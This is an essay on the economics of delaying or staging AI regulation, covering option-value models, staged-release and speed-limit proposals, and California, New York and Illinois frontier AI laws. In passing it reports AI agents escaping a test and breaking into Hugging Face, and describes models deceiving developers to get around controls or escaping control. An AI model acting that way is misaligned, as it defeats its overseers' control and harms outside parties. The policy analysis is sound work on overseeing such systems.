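One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. Some experts later said the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few other committee members had discussed it during a break. They thought it wouldn't work because distributing and giving the vaccine would take too long once people began to fall ill.

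## When does waiting for evidence pay off?

The expert who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine in 1976 was proposing that the government buy it immediately but decide whether to vaccinate people only after seeing if the virus spread. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value."

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of waiting for evidence before developing wild land. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam would gain a country $10 million if few people would miss the valley, but cost it $12 million if many would. If the chance that few would miss it is 60 per cent, building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or $1.2 million, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a survey will settle the question within a year, and a year's delay would reduce the gain to $9 million. A government that waits can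 build only if the answer is favourable, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 9, or $5.4 million.

Waiting is worth more here because the survey will arrive, the government will act on it, and the loss of the valley would be permanent. If any of these were false, most of the advantage would disappear.

Frontier AI and the laws that regulate it can both be hard to undo, so supporters and opponents of regulation can each argue that waiting has option value. Vetoing a bill leaves the state free to pass a better law later, and holding back a model leaves open the choice of never releasing it.

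### An illustration

The following figures are invented to show how the decision to delay a law works. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the danger is real
- *h* be the chance that a real danger strikes before evidence of it arrives
- *H* be the loss if it strikes
- *e* be the share of that loss the law would prevent
- *C* be the cost of having the law in the meantime

Acting now pays if:

*e* × *p* × *h* × *H* > *C*

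The formula includes *h* because a legislature that gets the evidence before the disaster can pass the law then. Passing it before the evidence arrives helps only if the disaster would have come first.

If the loss is $500 billion, *h* is 0.3, and a law costing $100 million would prevent a fifth of the loss, the expected benefit of acting now is *p* × $30 billion. The law therefore breaks even when *p* is about 0.33 per cent. A legislator who puts *p* at 5 per cent expects the early law to save $1.5 billion and votes for it. One who puts *p* at 0.1 per cent expects the law to save $30 million, which is less than its cost, and waits.

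Now suppose evidence nearly always comes first, so that *h* is only 0.01. The expected benefit falls to *p* × $1 billion and the break-even value rises to 10 per cent. Both legislators wait, even though one thinks the danger is 50 times as likely as the other does. Settling that disagreement would not change the vote, which depends here on how soon they will learn more.

A law that legislators can't repeal makes waiting more attractive. Let *K* be the further cost of keeping the law after evidence has shown that the danger isn't real. Acting now then pays if:

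*e* × *p* × *h* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*

With the original *h* of 0.3 and a *K* of $1 billion, the break-even value of *p* rises from 0.33 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. With a *K* of $5 billion it is nearly 15 per cent, so the legislator who puts *p* at 5 per cent now waits. If repeal is difficult but possible, *K* should be multiplied by the chance that repeal fails, so a $5 billion burden with a one-in-five chance of failed repeal counts as $1 billion. A sunset clause helps by reducing that chance.

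The formula also assumes that a law passed later would work as well as one passed now, which is doubtful if developers have already published the weights of dangerous models. Suppose the late law would prevent only a tenth of the loss instead of a fifth, and that a real danger is certain to strike eventually. Even with an *h* of 0.01, acting now is worth *p* × $50.5 billion, because the late law can't restore the protection lost by waiting. The break-even value of *p* drops from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

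| Assumptions | Break-even *p* | Legislator at 5% | Legislator at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.3 | 0.33% | Acts | Waits |
| *h* = 0.01 | 10% | Waits | Waits |
| *h* = 0.3, and a needless law costs a further $1 billion | 3.5% | Acts | Waits |
| *h* = 0.3, and a needless law costs a further $5 billion | 15% | Waits | Waits |
| *h* = 0.01, and a late law works half as well | 0.2% | Acts | Waits |

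In practice, *h* has to include the time needed to pass a law as well as to get the evidence. SB 1047 took months to reach the governor, and would have taken longer still to go into effect if signed. If the legislature wouldn't act on the evidence, waiting has no option value, and the law's supporters should compare the law with permanent inaction.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The illustration assumes a fixed chance that evidence will arrive. Economists have modeled where the evidence comes from, but nearly all of their models concern delaying the technology. A veto lets the technology go ahead, so a politician can't simply cite their arguments for delay as reasons to veto a law.

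Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have switched by then won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the danger is real, but every year without a disaster is mildly good news:

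odds that the danger is real after *t* years = starting odds × exp(−λ*t*)

The yearly rate at which a real danger would appear is λ. In the numerical example, the initial chance that the danger is real is 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a real danger would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without any sign of it, the chance that it is real falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

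An industry should switch to the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The industries with the least dangerous uses go first. The others follow slowly, then faster as society becomes confident that no disaster is coming. In the example, half the industries can't switch back and the harm is between one and five times an industry's output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

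Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong, so faster growth means larger losses for the industries that are stuck with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a short delay matters little by comparison. Someone who thinks better AI will be easier to control should reject the assumption about damage, and with it much of the case for going slowly.

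Companies in the model switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. A different tax for each industry would correct this, but to set it the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage AI could do in each one. A well-chosen temporary ban on AI in the most dangerous industries would be cruder but still better than no rule.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most questionable assumption is that society learns equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They adopt it mainly for simplicity, and they concede that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. The more people use it, the more likely they are to discover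 a real harm.

In an invented example with two years and no discounting, a year of using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 and, if the system is harmful, damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 35 per cent, so a year of full use has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05. If only that year counted, society should leave the system unused. But a full release in the first year would reveal whether the system is harmful, and society would then withdraw a harmful system or gain another 1 from a harmless one in the second year. The two years together are worth −0.05 + 0.65, or 0.60, so a full release is better than leaving the system unused.

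Releasing the system to half the population would reveal a real harm only half the time. If no harm appears, everyone uses the system in the second year.

| Release in the first year | Expected value if society can withdraw the system | Expected value if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| To nobody | 0 | 0 |
| To half the population | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| To everybody | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Releasing the system widely is the best way to learn if society can withdraw it later, but otherwise a full release is a mistake and a limited one is still better than none. Suppose instead that a laboratory had an even chance of detecting a real harm before anybody used the system. Keeping the system in the laboratory for a year would then be worth 0.30 in both columns, which is more than any release that society can't reverse but less than a full release that it can reverse.

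Gans concludes that "a pause or delay is not necessarily a cautious approach" when people have to use a technology to discover its harms. He also points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that appear only across a whole society. For instance, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions use it.

He is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. The argument is much less reassuring about catastrophe, because society can learn from using AI if small harms come before large ones, but not if the first clear sign of danger is a mass-casualty attack.

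Gans adds that governments can learn from AI use in other countries, so each does too little of the learning itself. The same problem arises with laws, because a state can veto a bill and watch how a similar one works in a neighboring state. If every state does this, there will be no such law to learn from.

### Releasing a little at a time

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) look for a rule that lets society learn from the use of AI without exposing everyone to its risks. They assume that developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society is, and that a regulator can't find out what a developer really believes.

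Economists' usual remedy for a harmful product is to make the company pay for the harm. Suppose an AI system would earn its developer $50 million and, if harmful, would do $1 billion of damage. The public thinks the chance of harm is 10 per cent, so by its estimate the expected damage is $100 million and the developer shouldn't release the system. But a developer who puts the chance at 1 per cent expects to pay only $10 million, and goes ahead. A company that couldn't pay $1 billion has even less reason to hold back. A tax charged in advance could correct for the difference in beliefs, but it would have to be higher for optimistic developers, who would therefore pretend to be more worried than they are.

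Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, it limits the system to a group of test users, studies the results, and then either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this produces the best possible outcome for society without the regulator having to learn the developer's private opinion.

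The best number of test users depends on the ratio of the information's value to the harm the test itself might do. In one version of the formula, halving that ratio cuts the best number to a quarter. Developers left to themselves test on too many people because they expect less harm and bear only part of it.

Some companies already release models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use. Anthropic chose to restrict the release, and it could also have chosen when to end that stage. Under the two-stage rule, the regulator would decide when the stage ends.

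The two-stage rule works only for a product that someone can withdraw. When a release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues reduce the rule to an immediate choice between allowing the system and forbidding it. That is too simple for a technology that spreads one customer at a time. In the example based on Gans, releasing an irreversible system to half the population was still worthwhile because the other half could learn from it. But the immediate choice does fit a model whose weights a developer publishes online, since nobody can limit the copies to a test group.

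A speed limit handles the intermediate cases better. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that society learns from use and from the passage of time, that nobody can scale the technology back, and that the company may know more than the regulator. In the model, the regulator sets a maximum scale for each period, then raises the limit or holds it steady as evidence comes in.

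Suppose the regulator would allow a million users this year if it ran the project itself, so it sets that number as the company's limit. If the company has nothing to worry about, it expands to the limit, and society does as well as it would have under the regulator's own plan. If the company privately learns something alarming, it may stop at 200,000. The company is assumed to gain disproportionately from success or to suffer less from harm, so when it has reason to stop, society should want to stop too. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

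Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows. This guarantee is modest, because even if the company has privately learned that the technology is safe, the limit still restricts it and the public loses some of the benefit. The proof also depends on the company being at least as willing to take risks as society is, so it wouldn't cover a developer that was more cautious than its regulator.

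They don't say how low the limit should be or who should set it, and leave both questions to democratic debate. In the version of 2 June 2026, they thought the world was perhaps still some distance from needing any such policy, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive limit should respond to incidents like that, but the model can't determine by how much.

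### What the extra time is for

Time also helps if researchers use it to make AI safer. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a regulator who makes two promises about a leading AI company. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

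The company divides its growing computing power among paying customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the regulator has to make its promises without knowing whether it can keep them.

The numerical scenario comes mostly from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses the top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 per cent.

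Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, one halving takes about 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus the extra 12). No rule can therefore keep both of the regulator's promises unless safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57 per cent, as productive as assumed.

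Meeting that minimum isn't enough, because the company also has to develop the models. Gan offers a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone, then develops its models at the original pace and puts the rest of its computing power into safety. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes a much smaller share of it than before.

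If safety research is 69 per cent as productive as assumed, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a less burdensome version of the plan would leave about the same risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. Evidence about safety research is therefore valuable even to a regulator who has already decided to act.

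Slowing down can also make matters worse. In the model, each advance in capability adds risk, and so does each month that people spend with a dangerous system. A slower pace leaves the first risk unchanged and increases the second. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits the computing power used for development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers work with AI models 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points.

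The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. In the basic scenario, an early pause is best because the current model is fairly safe and what researchers learn makes every later model safer. With the usual amount of safety research, a month-long pause no longer reduces the risk if it starts after about month 15.9. By then the model is so dangerous that living with it for another month adds more risk than the research removes. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of the early findings go out of date, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2.

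These figures illustrate one group's judgements, and the 75 per cent is far above the medians in surveys of AI researchers. A lower figure wouldn't change the 57 and 69 per cent thresholds as long as the ceiling fell in proportion. But the model assumes that outside assessors can measure the monthly danger and that inspectors can tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, both of which are hard today.

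Legislators should also look closely at any monthly ceiling on risk. The scenario's ceiling is a little under 5 per cent a month for all companies together, which allows a total risk of up to 77 per cent over 30 months. The plan's actual risk is much lower only because the company stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Which assumptions fit frontier AI?

The models give different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn and what they can undo.

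| Model | Where learning or protection comes from | Can society reverse the technology? | What the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time without a disaster | In some industries | Slow adoption that speeds up later |
| Gans | Use, compared with laboratory tests | Considers both cases | Wide release if reversible and learned by use, otherwise more caution |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited release | Yes, in the main case | Test, then approve or withdraw |
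| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | A limit that changes with the evidence |
| Gan | Safety research of unknown productivity | No | Early safety research, if it is productive enough |

A company that runs a frontier AI model on its own servers can switch it off for everybody within hours, so a limited release followed by approval or withdrawal is realistic. A company that publishes the weights can't take them back, but it could offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights only after people had used it for a while. Withdrawal doesn't erase what an attacker has already learned, and it becomes politically difficult once hospitals and businesses depend on the model.

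Some learning about frontier AI is close to the laboratory learning that favours delay, such as testing whether a model helps novices more than a search engine does. But some faults appear only after release, as Bing Chat's did. The evaluation gap also limits laboratory learning, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a test can do damage outside the laboratory. A regulator should therefore treat some tests as small releases and set limits on them.

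Years without a disaster are weak evidence that frontier AI is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a single danger that, if real, would cause harm at a steady rate, so each year without a disaster is reassuring about the next. But a safe year with today's models is much weaker evidence about models with new capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman also use a timescale of decades, which fits the spread of AI through the economy better than the development of new models, because companies replace models within months.

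The case for holding back the technology is strongest when the main fear is a sudden catastrophe from a model that nobody can recall, provided that somebody does useful research in the meantime. A limited release will probably teach society more than a delay if the main fear is a series of smaller harms from a model that a company can switch off. SB 1047 covered both kinds of model. It required tests before release but had no stage at which a regulator would examine the results of a limited release and decide what came next.

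The decision-maker in all five models also has abilities that few legislatures have. In most of them, the regulator knows the chance and size of the harm, or has a settled estimate of each. It can see how widely the technology has spread, it revises its beliefs correctly, and in most of the models it changes the rules as soon as it learns something. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the figures their answer depends on. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can know less than the company, but it still needs its own evidence and the power to move the limit.

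A legislature knows less than that and needs a new majority for every change, which strengthens the case for letting a specialist body update the rules. But the legislature would also have to decide how that body could drop a rule that proved unnecessary, which the models largely leave out.

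## Which laws can be passed without agreeing on the size of the risk?

If one legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, they will rarely agree on how much protection is worth paying for. But they can both vote for a law that gives them information they both want, or one whose heavier duties take effect only if the danger appears.

A low cost alone isn't enough. In the earlier illustration, a $100 million law would prevent a fifth of a $500 billion loss, and a real danger had a 30 per cent chance of striking before evidence of it arrived. That law broke even when the chance of a real danger was about 0.33 per cent. A law that costs a tenth as much and prevents a tenth as much breaks even at the same figure, so the sceptical legislator still votes no. But a law that makes companies report their test results also produces information that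 both legislators want, the worried one because it might justify a stricter law and the sceptic because it might show that a stricter law would be a waste.

### The report that followed the veto

The experts whom Newsom asked for help on the day of the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it accepted more kinds of evidence than many of SB 1047's opponents had.

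Some opponents had dismissed the harms the bill was meant to prevent as theoretical because none had happened. Bommasani and colleagues also count predictions as evidence if they rest on simulations, comparisons with other industries, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They also cite the Stern Review, a British government study that used economic models to estimate the cost of climate change. It put the long-term loss from inaction at 5 per cent of output a year, and possibly 20 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for cutting emissions. Nobody has a comparably tested model of AI risk, so the example supports using forecasts in general more than it supports any particular forecast about AI.

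There was also new evidence that Newsom could accept without waiting for an attack. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and the company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But the second claim was OpenAI's own judgement of products it sold, so Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify".

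The trust part relies on companies' disclosures, which were limited. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release. To verify the disclosures, the group favoured testing by outsiders, who are more numerous and more independent than a company's own staff. But many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who test their models for safety flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from such bans.

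The group also supported whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, as they do in aviation and medicine. Companies often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, and too many trivial reports can hide the serious ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended starting with a short list of serious events and expanding it later.

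The California governor's report contains very little about liability, the rules for who pays after somebody is hurt. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complained that this would stall liability bills until at least 2026, because legislators would expect Newsom to veto them. Harris had reviewed a draft of the report. He and Stein thought scams, deepfakes and biased software already gave the state enough evidence to act.

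Legislators can also pass a liability law without agreeing on the size of the risk. The law makes developers compensate people their models hurt, so a developer who thinks its model is harmless expects to pay nothing. But a victim may struggle to prove that a particular model helped an attacker, and the threat of damages does little to restrain a developer that is overconfident or couldn't afford to pay.

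### A safety plan that the company writes

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as building on the experts' recommendations. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The new design therefore made little difference to the Senate vote but produced a bill the governor would sign.

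California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" but doesn't bar the release of any model. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in response. It must also cover the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models the company uses only internally. The company has to follow its framework, review it every year, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

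A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

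A legislator can vote for SB 53 without estimating the danger, because the law leaves that to the company. This is also its main weakness. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by publishing a feeble plan and following it exactly. Developers risk a penalty if they break their promises, which gives them all a reason to promise little and be vague. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a plan.

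Critics call disclosure that changes nothing "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues answer that public information lets journalists, researchers and officials put pressure on companies, especially if the government has planned how to use it. That is plausible when readers can compare companies' plans and customers care about the difference. Disclosure won't stop a determined company from releasing a dangerous model, though SB 1047's ban might have. A legislator who thinks the danger is grave and close could reasonably support SB 53 for the evidence it provides and still consider it far too weak as protection.

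*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But not everyone accepts disclosure. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the trade group TechNet opposed it unless it was amended further, according to a California Assembly analysis.

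### Reporting what goes wrong

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, as the experts had advised. It covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury that results from stolen weights or a loss of control over a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

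Most near misses fall outside that definition. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, deceives nobody, and is shut down before it hurts anyone. The developer wouldn't have to report the escape, although regulators might learn more from it than from a year of uneventful releases. In aviation, pilots can report near misses confidentially, and investigators use the reports to find faults before they cause fatal accidents.

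California keeps the incident reports confidential, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines them and removes names. Because so few companies are involved, the office may find it hard to write an informative summary without revealing which company it describes.

The whistleblower rules can expose some of what companies leave out. A protected employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger can report it to the Attorney General, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem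 has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The state also did not adopt the legal protection for outside researchers that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended.

### Checking that companies keep their promises

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law resembles SB 53, but it requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services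 to supervise developers, who pay for it.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

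An audit can reduce uncertainty about whether a company does what it says. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a company that carefully follows a poor safety plan, so approval wouldn't show that the model is safe.

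The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois text bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The rules don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

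This is a serious problem in other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of the readings. Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

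Illinois could copy the random assignment and central fund, since developers there already have to pay a share of the state's administrative costs. Rechecking would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two competent people may disagree about whether a company has properly assessed a new model's danger.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on who is qualified to assess AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 directs the state to set up a way to qualify and designate independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). The Assembly had approved it by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency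 and integrity (CIO Dive).

These laws address doubts about the assessors. They appeal to people who disagree about AI because both sides want competent tests. But official recognition can make a weak test look authoritative. An early version of SB 813 could have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have given companies a reason to get certified, but a carelessly issued certificate would have weakened victims' claims as well as misled the public.

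| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Trigger | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Size of model and company; a new release; an incident (15 days to report) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
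| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above the same compute and revenue figures | Publish a detailed safety plan; report incidents to the state | Size; a new release; an incident (72 hours) | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute and revenue figures as California | Similar to SB 53, with a yearly independent audit | Size; a new release; an incident (72 hours); the calendar for audits | In force from 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
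| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI systems | Meet the state's requirements for recognition | Designation by the state | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity | The state registry | Signed 9 September 2026 |

### Do the state laws conflict?

The three frontier laws fit together fairly well so far, although technology companies often object that they can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and DLA Piper (2026) considers the laws very similar except for the audits. The laws would conflict if obeying one meant breaking another, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states, and passing the Illinois audit breaks no rule in California.

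Duplication is a more realistic complaint. Levi and colleagues describe "an emerging patchwork" of laws. A developer that fails to report one incident could face penalties in three states. To limit the overlap, California's SB 53 lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead if the state judges it at least as strict. Illinois has a similar clause, but the federal rule must also require independent audits. Both states also block cities from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

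A drawback of the similarity is that all three states share any flaw in the common template, such as ignoring near misses, and none can learn from another's better rule. Illinois's audits are useful partly because they are different. After a few years, legislators could compare how companies behaved before and after the first audits. The comparison will be rough because there is no obvious group of unaudited companies to compare them with. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law reaches developers anywhere if people in the state can use their models. The same few companies will therefore be subject to all three laws.

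Because of that reach, Illinois legislators have also in effect ordered audits for companies based in California. People who think AI is a national question, as Zoe Lofgren does, can object to this even when the laws are compatible.

### Thresholds that change

All three laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better methods may also let dangerous models fall below it, so a fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

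Bommasani and colleagues accepted training compute as an easy first filter but advised against using it alone. They were also wary of thresholds based on company size, because a small firm can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek had done. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that the state may then need another law.

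Legislators who disagree about where the technology is going can let an agency change the threshold without a new vote, so that none of them has to predict it. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. The final law only tells the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. From 2029, Illinois's emergency agency will also recommend updates. These recommendations don't change a company's duties unless the legislature acts on them.

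The European Union's AI Act gives officials more freedom. By default, a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The European Commission can also consider other signs, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The law also creates a panel of independent scientists who can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model below the threshold that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to act.

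An alert lets experts respond to a particular model that the drafters of the law didn't foresee. It works only if the experts learn enough about the model, and they may depend on the company for that information. The Commission can also disregard the alert. Still, the public could more easily hold officials responsible for ignoring a specific written warning than for failing to notice a danger themselves.

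Opponents of delegation can fairly say that somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies a new duty, and that the officials or scientists who decide may be as divided as the legislators were. Delegation is useful when specialists have better evidence than legislators and can revise decisions faster. It is a poor way to decide how much danger the public should accept, because technical training gives nobody special authority over that. Legislators can keep that decision by writing the power's purpose and limits into the law and reviewing how the agency uses it.

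Any threshold also needs somebody outside the companies to check which of them are above it. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest had broken the law or had decided that their software wasn't covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI laws could fail in the same way if developers alone decide whether the laws cover them. Before the Department of Technology recommends a definition, it must now consider how easily outsiders can verify who meets it.

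### Rules that wait for a capability

An if-then rule sets out in advance the precautions a developer must take if its model shows a certain capability. For example, if a test shows that a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, the company can't release it without specified safeguards.

A simple calculation shows why two legislators who disagree about the danger can both vote for such a rule. Suppose a rule would prevent *B* dollars of harm if the danger is real, and would cost *C* dollars whenever it is in force. With *p* as the chance that the danger is real, an ordinary rule pays if:

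*p* × *B* > *C*

If *B* is $10 billion and *C* is $1 billion, the rule is worth passing only when *p* is above 10 per cent, so a legislator who puts *p* at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent both vote no.

Now suppose the rule takes effect only after a test detects the danger. Let *t* be the chance that the test detects a real danger, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when there is none. Ignoring the cost of the test, the rule pays if:

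*p* × *t* × (*B* − *C*) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

With a perfect test, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, and the rule is worth passing however small *p* is. If the danger never appears, the rule burdens nobody. With a test that catches 80 per cent of real dangers and gives a false alarm 0.5 per cent of the time, the rule is worth passing when *p* is above about 0.07 per cent, so both legislators vote yes. If false alarms rise to 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 1.4 per cent and the sceptic votes no again.

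The legislators' disagreement about the danger now matters less than the quality of the test, which researchers can study. But a legislator who thinks the danger is very likely may not want to wait for a test that misses a fifth of real cases. With the better test, one who puts *p* above about 36 per cent would prefer a rule that applies from the start.

AI companies already use rules of this kind in their own safety plans. In early 2025 Anthropic required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. That May it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Acting on an inconclusive result makes missed dangers less likely but false alarms more common. Google set an "early warning" level below the capability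 it considered critical, which gives it time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning level for cyberattacks.

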